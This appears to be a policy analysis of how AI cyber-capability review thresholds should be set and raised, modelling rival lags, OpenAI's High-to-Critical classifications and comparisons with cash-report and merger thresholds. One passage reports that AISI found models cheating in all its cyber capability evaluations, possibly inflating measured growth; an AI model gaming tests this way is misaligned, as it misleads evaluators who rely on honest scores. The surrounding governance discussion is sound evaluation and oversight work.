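Suppose the agency keeps its threshold at the highest level of ability that defences can handle, and raises it as those defences improve. The leading model's ability doubles every *D* months, the threshold doubles every *E* months, and a rival trails the leader by *L* months. The leader is exactly at the threshold today, and that level is defined as 1.

After *t* months the threshold has risen to 2^(*t*/*E*). The rival is where the leader was *L* months earlier, at 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*). It crosses when the exponents are equal:

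(*t* − *L*)/*D* = *t*/*E*, which gives *t* = *L* / (1 − *D*/*E*).

This works only if *E* is longer than *D*. If they are equal, the rival stays the same distance below the threshold indefinitely. If *E* is shorter, defences are improving faster than models, so the rival never reaches the threshold and the leader soon drops below it too.

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 6 months and an assumed *E* of 12 months, *D*/*E* is about 0.39 and the rival crosses after 6/0.61, or about 9.9 months. If defences do not improve, *D*/*E* is zero and the rival crosses after 6 months. Doubling what defences can tolerate every year would be a considerable achievement, but it would delay the crossing by less than four months.

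The table gives the number of months until the rival crosses for other values of *L* and *E*, with the doubling time held at 4.7 months.

| Tolerable level doubles every | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 6 | *L* = 7 | *L* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| 8 months | 2.4 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 29.1 |
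| 6 months | 4.6 | 18.5 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

Doubling the lag doubles the selective period. Better defences also lengthen it, slightly at first and then much more. With a six-month lag, shortening *E* from 24 months to 12 adds about 2.4 months, while shortening it from 8 to 6 adds about 13. The doubling time matters only if defences are improving. If they aren't, the selective period equals the lag.

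There is no agreed way to measure *E*, so 12 months is a guess. An agency could estimate *E* by attacking an up-to-date replica of a typical hospital network every year. If breaking in required a model with a 4-hour time horizon one January and a 6-hour horizon the next, the tolerable level would have risen by half in a year, and *E* would be 12 × ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 20 months.

In the meantime, one can calculate how fast defences would have to improve for Kaushik to be wrong. A rival six months behind would need more than 12 months only if *E* were shorter than 9.4 months, and a rival four months behind only if *E* were shorter than about 7. Project Glasswing's record doesn't suggest anything that fast, since maintainers had fixed about 4% of reported open-source flaws by November 2026. A hospital can also raise the tolerable level without repairs, by separating its networks or hiring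 someone to watch for alarms, but those measures take money and staff as well.

The time until the rival crosses the threshold also depends on where the threshold starts. If the agency sets it *m* doublings above the leader, the rival crosses after (*L* + *mD*) / (1 − *D*/*E*) months. With *m* = 1 and the other values from the worked example, the rival crosses after 17.6 months. The threshold covers no model for the first 7.7 months, then covers the leader but not the rival for 9.9 months, as before. With *m* = −1, which puts the threshold at half the leader's level, the rival crosses in about two months.

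The formula assumes that the threshold rises continuously. If the agency revised it in steps instead, the threshold would be too low between revisions, and rivals could cross it sooner than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the rival repeats the leader's progress at the same pace, which is harder to justify.

### How fast hacking ability doubles

The figure of 4.7 months comes from AISI's February 2026 estimate of how quickly the 80% time horizon of the best models had grown since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can complete, imply a similar 4.2 months for software.

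In November 2025, three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been 8 months. Assuming a six-month lag and defences that double every year, an agency using that figure would have expected a selective period of 18 months, instead of the 9.9 months that the February figure gives. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months reflects how much the estimate depends on individual models, but evidently not how much the trend can change.

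The trend may have changed again. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tasks are poorly suited to answering this, because the longest takes a human only about 12 hours and the tasks are now mostly too easy for both models.

A faster trend would shorten the selective period only modestly. If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to 3 and the other inputs stayed the same, the rival would cross the threshold after 8 months instead of 9.9. But the lag might change too. A rival six months behind has 41% of the leader's time horizon when the doubling time is 4.7 months, but only 25% when it is 3 months, so it would have a larger gap to close in the same time.

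Test conditions affect the trend as well as the scores. AISI found that raising the inference compute limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating could inflate the growth rate if newer models cheat more. An agency should therefore calculate *D* from its own tests, under the conditions it uses for designation, rather than use the 4.7-month figure from tests with a different compute limit.

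### How far behind the rivals are

*L* should be the lag of the slowest closed American developer still at the frontier when estimating how soon every frontier release will be covered. The lag of open-weight models shows when the baseline will reach the threshold.

The lag between the leading closed developers has been very short. Around the time of the order, Anthropic was warning that rivals could have models comparable to Mythos Preview within a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, completing the attack within weeks of Mythos Preview's first success in April 2026. OpenAI almost certainly did not copy Mythos Preview that quickly. The two companies were probably developing similar abilities in parallel, so the result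 is of little use for estimating how long a weaker developer would take.

According to NIST, four publicly released closed models had completed the range by the summer of 2026, though some may share a developer. There seems to be no published lag on these tests for SpaceX or Meta, the developers that looked likely to escape coverage in August. Kaushik's claim depends most on those two developers' lags.

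The best measurements are of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with older closed models on 70 isolated hacking tasks and on AISI's cyber ranges. It put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The table adds Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested later that month, with lags calculated from the published results.

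| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, average steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones, average steps | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
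| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, at least one completion | Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 months |

The headline estimate of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model trailed by more than seven months on the cyber range, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, but a threshold based on network attacks would depend on such results.

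The lag depends heavily on how a threshold is worded. Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A rule covering any model that finishes at least once would have included it about three months after Mythos Preview, but a rule requiring three completions in ten attempts would have left it out.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of about 76% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code, with none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it with 20 on average. The Decoder's headline suggests distillation,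 or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense if the outputs came from models whose filters block exploit-writing, because the training data would then contain few examples of it.

AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump put the leaders one doubling above the old trend and open developers stay on that trend, they would lag the new level by 6 + 4.7 = 10.7 months. With defences doubling every year, they would need 17.6 months to cross a threshold set at that level. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

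Lower prices make the lag smaller in practice. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but the extra attempts help only on tasks where the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

### OpenAI's record, from High to Critical

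OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also sets cyber thresholds. It classifies models that could enable serious cyberattacks as High or, above that, Critical. These classifications are dated, so they show which models met a threshold as capabilities improved.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Cyber classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| 2 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not High |
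| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Probably High |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | High |
| 26 June (preview) | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August | Astra, unreleased | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September | Astra, unreleased | Critical |

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was OpenAI's first launch at High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning level on all three of OpenAI's tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The difference between the two models was not obviously large. They did equally well on hacking challenges, and the newer model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for the older one.

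OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the first general-purpose one with protections for High cyber capability. OpenAI began treating its Instant models, which it designs for quick answers, as High later. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes largely the same safety approach as for the previous Instant model. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High, so GPT-5.3 Instant was below the threshold.

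The classification of GPT-5.5 itself is an inference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions special testing of its advanced cyber capabilities, and it would be odd if the main model ranked below its Instant version. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that OpenAI had placed its earlier systems at High, not Critical. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes a direct statement that OpenAI assessed the model as High and below Critical.

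Astra followed quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after recent internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 August and adds that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification after further tests.

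OpenAI's High rating stopped distinguishing between its main releases within about three months. In February, only one model, specialised for programming, was rated High. From May onward, every model in the table was rated High or above, including the Instant one. This is blanket coverage within one company, and it came sooner than Kaushik's 6 months. It does not measure the follower lag between companies, because OpenAI's teams can share methods and data freely.

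The step from High to Critical took 208 days. On AISI's trend, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about 2.7-fold in that time. The gap between High and Critical seems to be much larger than that growth, which fits AISI's finding that newer models were ahead of the trend. But the interval is hard to interpret, because OpenAI assigned High before it was sure the model qualified. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls High "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking weakened in long scenarios that required it to keep a coherent plan. If the first model that truly met the High threshold came later than February, the interval was even shorter.

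For the same reason, a government would probably start covering every frontier release before all of them actually reach its threshold. An agency that covers any model it can't confidently clear will cover some that are below the threshold, and will do so more often as its tests become too easy to show a model's limits.

### What could make the wait longer

Kaushik's "every" is too strong if it includes small, cheap models. GPT-5.3 Instant was below OpenAI's High threshold in March, when the company's larger models were above it, and developers will keep releasing models for tasks such as summarising email that need little hacking skill. Because of such models, a threshold could continue to exclude some releases for years. But a threshold that excludes only small models doesn't help reviewers choose among the flagship models, and reviewers wouldn't have spent much time on the small ones anyway.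 The Instant line also went from below High to above it in just two months.

More seriously, test scores may not carry over to defended networks. AISI says its trend does not show how these abilities translate to real, defended systems. OpenAI notes that its test ranges have no monitoring that could interrupt an attack and lack the clutter of a network in real use, which makes the best route easier to find.

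How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If tests exaggerate every model's real ability by the same factor, the leader and its rivals all cross the true danger level later, but the time between them does not change. The threshold would start covering models too early, but would take just as long to go from covering the first model to covering every frontier release. If test scores are growing faster than real ability, the true doubling time is longer than 4.7 months, and the selective period is also longer than estimated if defences are improving. A true doubling time of 8 months would again give a selective period of 18 months in the worked example.

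Progress could also slow. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers can't increase their spending exponentially forever, and they cite a forecast that high-quality training text could run out by 2026. But AISI's measurements show no slowdown in hacking ability up to the spring of 2026, so the forecast isn't a reliable reason to expect one. A slowdown would also keep a threshold selective only if it affected the companies still below it. If the leader slowed first, perhaps because it had reached a ceiling on useful performance, its rivals would catch up.

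### Whether 6 to 12 months is right

The formula gives 4 to 16 months for a lag of 4 to 7 months, a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and defences that at best double what they can tolerate every nine months. Kaushik's range falls well within that and is a reasonable estimate for a threshold that starts at the leading model's level. However, the inputs are too uncertain to support so narrow a range, since the lag that matters most is unmeasured and *E* is a guess.

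Events since April 2026 suggest that his estimate was, if anything, too long for thresholds near the level of Mythos Preview. By the time the agencies finished the framework in August, several closed models had completed The Last Ones, and an open-weight model had completed it once. A threshold at that level would have covered models from at least two developers from the start. For a much higher threshold, his estimate could easily be too short. In December, AISI announced that two models had solved its harder Zero Energy range, both from OpenAI.

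The classified threshold could be at either level or somewhere else, so the starting point matters more than the exact dates. If the agencies set it at Astra's level on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI declared that model Critical, a rival six months behind would cross it at the start of March 2027 if defences did not change, or around the end of June if the tolerable level doubled every year. A closed developer that stays as close to the leader as OpenAI did in April would cross it well before either date.

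## Raising the threshold by review, by schedule or as defences improve

A threshold set at the level of the best model in September 2026 could cover every leading developer by the following spring or summer. Someone has to decide whether to move it before then, but the order only requires agencies to "maintain" the benchmarking process, without specifying how. Officials could review the threshold at intervals, use a formula to raise it automatically, or leave it unchanged until tests show that defences have improved.

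### Review by officials

Under periodic review, officials look at the threshold on set dates and decide whether it still makes sense. They need recent scores for the leading models and their rivals, evidence about defences, and a clear idea of what the threshold is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on rules that use computing power, lists developments that could justify a change. Regulators may learn more about which models are risky, the balance between attack and defence may shift, or society may get better at coping with capable models. The main advantage of a review over a formula is that officials can weigh all of these.

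The main weakness of periodic review is delay. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading model's time horizon grows about 2.4-fold between six-monthly reviews and 5.9-fold between yearly ones. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is meant to follow. If it follows defences, and the level they can tolerate doubles every year, the threshold is at half the right level just before a yearly review, which is an acceptable error. If officials want to use the threshold to select a few models for deep testing, it has to keep up with the models themselves, and a year between reviews is far too long.

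Suppose officials reset the threshold to the leader's level at each review, but testing and approval take two months. A rival six months behind the leader then crosses the new threshold four months after it takes effect.

| Time between reviews | Growth of the leading model | Time with selective coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3-fold | All of it |
| 4 months | 1.8-fold | All of it |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 4 months of 6 |
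| 12 months | 5.9-fold | 4 months of 12 |
| 24 months | 34-fold | 4 months of 24 |

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends checking whether a threshold needs updating at least every couple of months. Checking that frequently would keep this threshold selective, but two months is too short to build new tests, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. Officials could do a quick check every two months using existing scores, and leave new tests and replica networks to a fuller yearly review, the interval set in California law.

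Even frequent reviews can go wrong if officials expect growth to slow. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that institutions often fail to take exponential trends seriously until it is too late. One of its examples is the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

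Reviews also give interested parties a date to plan around. Developers can press for a higher threshold shortly before a release, and an agency that values early access to models can delay raising it. Because the American threshold is classified, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was left unchanged after careful review or never reviewed. The agencies could publish the date of each review and whether the threshold changed, which would reveal little about its level.

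### The EU's unused power

The European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act but has not done so. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but lets it judge when an amendment is necessary. The Commission can make the change without new legislation, although the European Parliament and national governments normally have three months to object.

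Pressure to use the power grew in 2025. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that in July, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models urged a higher threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted one, to ease the burden on their own companies. That interest is a reason to treat the two governments' position with caution, but experts who did not share it had also favoured a higher threshold. The Commission said it would brief member states on its plans that September.

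In October, the Commission's own research centre published Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which proposed regular reviews and continuing expert assessment. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that six months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, though observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the coming months.

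The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act. When the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act's scientific panel met on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control and other subjects. The Commission's account of the meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no revision of the threshold. As of late November 2026, the Commission had apparently not used its power to revise the threshold.

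A single increase wouldn't have solved the problem for long. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi said the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. At the estimated rate, compute would have doubled five times in that period, growing 32-fold. Raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26 would have covered only about 20 months of that growth, so the new threshold would already have been about ten months out of date.

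The Commission has some reason to be cautious. A developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, so a low threshold need not settle how the Commission treats a model. Frequent changes would also make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to a model they are about to train. But neither is a reason for officials to go years without publishing a decision either way.

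Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, expect thresholds to go out of date by default. They identify three obstacles to updating them: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that agencies will extend their powers, and agencies may lack the necessary staff or knowledge. They suggest reviews at predictable times, a written purpose that limits what an update can do, and a competent body with enough data to carry it out. The US order makes the NSA responsible for updates, and the NSA has the expertise, but the order includes neither scheduled reviews nor a written purpose that limits updates.

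### Raising the threshold by formula

An automatic rule avoids waiting for a decision. If the threshold starts at *T*₀ and doubles every *S* months, its level after *t* months is

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ × 2^(*t*/*S*).

A threshold of 8 hours that doubles every year reaches 16 hours after one year and 32 after two. Once officials have chosen *S*, the rule needs no further data, and developers can work out in advance whether it will cover a model they plan to release.

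Whoever chooses *S* has most of the power. Developers benefit from a short doubling period and hold much of the evidence about how fast models will improve. The United States relied on an industry forecast when it raised its supercomputer limit too far in 2002. A developer could also avoid review by holding a model back until the next increase. If the threshold doubled every January, a company that finished a model in November might well wait until then. Monthly increases of about 6% would also double the threshold in a year, but would give developers much less reason to wait.

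The formula gives the wrong threshold if its forecast is wrong. If an agency had set *S* at 8 months, AISI's estimate in November 2025, and model capability had then doubled every 4.7 months, the threshold would have risen 2.8-fold in a year while capability rose 5.9-fold. Relative to the leading model, the threshold would have fallen to less than half its original level.

A correct forecast of models' progress can be more dangerous than an incorrect one if defences improve more slowly than models. If the threshold starts at the level that defences can tolerate and doubles every 4.7 months, while that level doubles every 12, the threshold will be 2.9 times too high after one year and 8.6 times too high after two. It would still cover only a few models, but only because it left increasingly dangerous ones uncovered.

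### Cash reports and merger filings

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) explains that the Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The 1972 threshold was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. By that year, the number of reports had risen by about 62% since fiscal year 2002, and inflation may have been one reason.

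Banks filed 20.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024 (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings*, 2025) and about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a lawmakers' letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's main portal. A threshold that rose with inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

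The Treasury set the threshold by regulation, so it could change it without Congress's permission. Congress also required the Treasury to review the amount and report by January 2022. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) advanced a bill that would raise the reporting thresholds and index them to inflation. A Senate bill would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and adjust it every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).

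FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that the Treasury might raise the threshold, though it had left an increase out of a related proposal (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By September the Treasury Secretary was telling Congress that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). The standard threshold was still $10,000 that month, 54 years after the Treasury set it.

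Investigators have reasons to like the low threshold. The IRS, the US tax agency, reports that nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in cash reports. Its investigators searched the reports an average of 866,178 times a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026). These figures don't show how many cases depended on the reports, but a report can become useful years later, and storing it costs the government little. Reviewing an AI model, however, takes scarce experts weeks, so an agency doesn't have the capacity to cover models on the chance that a few will turn out to matter.

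The US threshold for merger notification, by contrast, is updated on a schedule. Companies must notify competition authorities before completing a large merger. The original 1976 law set the basic threshold at $15 million, and in 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and added a formula for updating it. Since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the amount every year in line with gross national product, a measure of the economy's total income. The threshold reached $126.4 million in 2025. Because Congress settled the formula in advance, the yearly change is routine and needs no new legislation.

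Even a threshold set in money requires a choice of index. The merger threshold is tied to gross national product, which rises with real growth as well as prices, so the threshold stays roughly constant relative to the size of the economy. Tying it to consumer prices would instead keep its purchasing power constant. But official statisticians publish both figures, and no single company can do much to change either.

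An index of hacking ability would be much easier to dispute than a price index. AISI's measure depends on the token limit, on estimates of how long tasks take people, and on tests that the best models have largely outgrown. A few developers produce all the models that set the trend, so one company could lower the index for months by delaying a release. A price index also changes slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. The $10,000 threshold needed to rise about 7.3-fold over 51 years to keep up with inflation. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading model's ability grows by that much in under 14 months.

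A more basic difference is that inflation changes what $10,000 is worth, so raising a monetary threshold restores its original value. A model that can complete an eight-hour attack in 2026 can still do so in 2027, even if better models exist by then. If the bank it could attack has not improved its defences, the danger is the same. An automatic increase in a capability threshold therefore exempts more capable models, and needs a separate argument that they have become safe enough. This may be why legislators find monetary thresholds easier to index. Weil and colleagues note that the final draft of SB 1047, a California AI bill from 2024, had no mechanism for updating its scope except an adjustment for inflation.

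### Expiry unless renewed

A threshold can also expire on a set date unless officials renew it. FinCEN uses this method for temporary orders limited to particular areas. *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (National Law Review, 2026) describes one that requires cheque cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico. Each order lasts up to 180 days, and the current one runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027.

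Unlike a review date, an expiry date forces officials to decide. They still need the same data as for a review, and they can renew out of habit. FinCEN has been issuing and renewing its border orders since early 2025. At the 4.7-month doubling time, the leading model improves about 2.4-fold in one 180-day period, so even one careless renewal could leave a capability threshold well behind.

The agency also has to decide what happens if it does not renew the threshold before it expires. If the threshold lapsed, the most dangerous model of the year could escape review because the renewal was late, and developers would have a reason to delay the renewal. If the old threshold stayed in force, the expiry date would have no effect. The agency could instead have the threshold rise automatically, say from 8 hours to 12, unless the NSA Director gives written reasons to keep the old level. The reasons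 could be classified, but an inspector or a congressional committee with the right clearance could check that they exist. The increase should be small because it could take effect before defences are ready.

### Waiting until defences improve

The agency could instead raise the threshold only when defences reach specified levels. This fits the reason for calibrating to defences, but it needs data that nobody seems to collect in full. The vulnerability clearinghouse could record when each patch becomes available, but it would have to learn from system owners when they installed it.

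Consider a threshold at an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, the level at which attacks on a regional bank became feasible in the earlier invented example. The agency could promise to raise it to 12 hours when both of the following are true:

- Out of 400 internet-facing systems chosen at random from regional banks, at least 90% received patches for flaws that attackers are known to use within 14 days of the patches' release.
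- A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds in no more than 4 of 200 attacks on up-to-date replicas of the banks' networks.

The test attack has to use a model at the new 12-hour threshold. If an 8-hour model's attack failed, that would show only that the banks can withstand models the current threshold already exempts, but the increase would also exempt models with horizons between 8 and 12 hours. If no model has exactly the right ability, the agency could approximate one by giving a stronger model fewer tokens.

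In the earlier example, a 5% success rate was enough for an attacker. If a 12-hour model's true rate against the replicas were still 5%, it would pass this test by luck about 3% of the time. If better defences had cut the rate to 1%, it would pass about 95% of the time. At around $170 per run, 200 runs would cost $34,000. The survey of patches would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and would also help show whether the replicas resemble real banks. Neither mark is enough alone, because a bank can patch quickly and still have a badly designed network, and a replica can be more secure than the banks it represents.

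Suppose the leading model has a horizon of 8 hours when the rule begins, horizons double every 4.7 months, and a rival trails by six months. If the level banks can withstand doubles every year, and the agency measures it promptly, the threshold rises to 12 hours after about 7 months and to 18 hours after about 14 months.

| Month | Threshold | Leader | Rival | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
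| 0 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours | Leader |
| 6 | 8 hours | 19 hours | 8 hours | Both |
| 7 | 12 hours | 22 hours | 9 hours | Leader |
| 8.7 | 12 hours | 29 hours | 12 hours | Both |
| 14 | 18 hours | 63 hours | 26 hours | Both |

The rival crosses the threshold in month 6, falls below it when the threshold rises in month 7, and crosses it again less than two months later. After that, the leader and the rival both stay covered, because they improve faster than the banks do. If the agency required the tests to be passed twice, three months apart, the threshold would first rise in month 10 and the rival would never drop out of coverage.

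This rule can give developers a reason to help defenders, since repairing banks' systems brings the next increase closer. The incentive may be weak, because a developer that pays for repairs also raises the threshold for its rivals. Banks could cheat by leaving neglected machines off the list from which the agency draws its sample, and an agency that wanted to see every model could cheat by choosing marks that no bank will ever reach. CISA would have a conflict of interest if it both ran programmes to improve defences and judged whether they had worked. Independent testers should therefore carry out the attacks, and the agency should fix the marks before it sees any results.

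The rule does leave blanket coverage in place for as long as defences lag, as Kaushik predicted, but the risk remains for just as long. Every model above the threshold can still break into the bank, and such a model is no safer because several companies now have one. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes a similar point about cheaper chips, which let more developers pass a compute threshold without changing how dangerous a model at that level is. A regulator can raise the threshold to lighten its workload, but it accepts more risk by doing so.

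The reply works well if coverage is meant to give defenders a head start, since they can use one with each new model. It works less well if the government also wants to restrict models and an open-weight model can already break into the bank. The reply also doesn't help reviewers decide which of several dangerous models to test first. For that, they would need to rank models by their scores above the threshold or compare them with one another.

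Some marks may take years to meet. A threshold that waited for governments to finish replacing current encryption would not rise until at least 2031. A regular review is therefore a useful backstop, because officials can check whether the marks still measure the right danger and whether coverage still does any good. Officials should have to explain any increase in the threshold made before the marks are met, so that they can't present a shortage of reviewers as an improvement in security.

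The conditional rule seems best for a threshold meant to mark danger. It requires data that are harder to obtain than the date on which a scheduled increase is due, but those data bear on whether a model has become less dangerous. An automatic increase is reasonable only if the agency checks that defences are keeping up, which amounts to applying the conditional rule.

### Whether the threshold should ever fall

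Compute thresholds may need to fall as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computing power. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it measures ability directly, but it may still need to fall if attacks become easier or defences get worse. For example, attackers could develop a scaffold that lets an 8-hour model do what once required a 16-hour one, or researchers could find a serious flaw in equipment that banks can't quickly replace. A real attack carried out with an uncovered model would be even stronger evidence that the threshold should fall.

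Financial regulators' experience suggests that it is hard to lower a threshold broadly and permanently. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect more information about transfers across US borders (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). The proposal would have lowered the threshold for some transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). By contrast, FinCEN's border order lowered the reporting threshold by 90%, but only for certain businesses in certain places and for 180 days at a time.

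An agency could lower a capability threshold in the same limited way. If a new scaffold doubled what models could do against banks, the agency could halve the threshold from 8 hours to 4 for 180 days, and keep it there longer only if new tests confirmed the danger. It should be able to lower the threshold faster than it can raise it, because a mistaken reduction would delay some developers, while waiting for complete evidence could leave a dangerous model unreviewed. The agency should also consider what attackers can already get. If open-weight models have reached 5 hours, covering closed models with 4-hour horizons would not reduce the capabilities available to attackers.

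Lowering the threshold could also cover models that customers already use. Anthropic's 18-day shutdown in June 2026 showed how disruptive it is to withdraw a model after release. The lower threshold should therefore normally apply to new models and major updates. For closed models already in use, the agency could ask developers to retest them and tighten their filters. It could reserve withdrawal for cases where the tests show a serious danger that filters can't contain.

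## Tying the threshold to what other models can do

A threshold that rises only when defences improve may leave every leading developer covered for years. An agency that can't review that many models could compare them with one another instead. A frontier-relative threshold covers models close to the best one. A baseline-relative threshold covers models that can do more than attackers can already do with what is freely available. People often confuse the two because both rise as models improve, but one can cover a model that the other doesn't.

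### Covering models near the best one

The August 2026 framework reportedly covers closed US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. If that phrase is the actual test, the threshold is relative to the frontier. The Center for American Progress similarly defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models, and calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". Taken literally, that definition covers only the leading model and any that tie with it, so a workable test should also include models within a set margin of the leader.

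Let *C* be the leading model's ability, measured for example by its 80% time horizon, and let *r* be the margin. The threshold covers any model with an ability of at least *C*/*r*. If the leader's ability doubles every *D* months, the leader was at *C*/*r* *D* × log₂(*r*) months ago. A model is therefore within a factor *r* of the leader exactly when it is within *D* × log₂(*r*) months of it. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the margins convert to months as follows.

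| Margin *r* | Covers models up to this far behind the leader |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 4.7 months |
| 3 | 7.4 months |
| 4 | 9.4 months |
| 10 | 15.6 months |

A developer six months behind the leader is not covered if *r* is 2, but is covered if *r* is 3. Companies and officials could both accept the phrase "state-of-the-art" and still disagree about which value of *r* it means.

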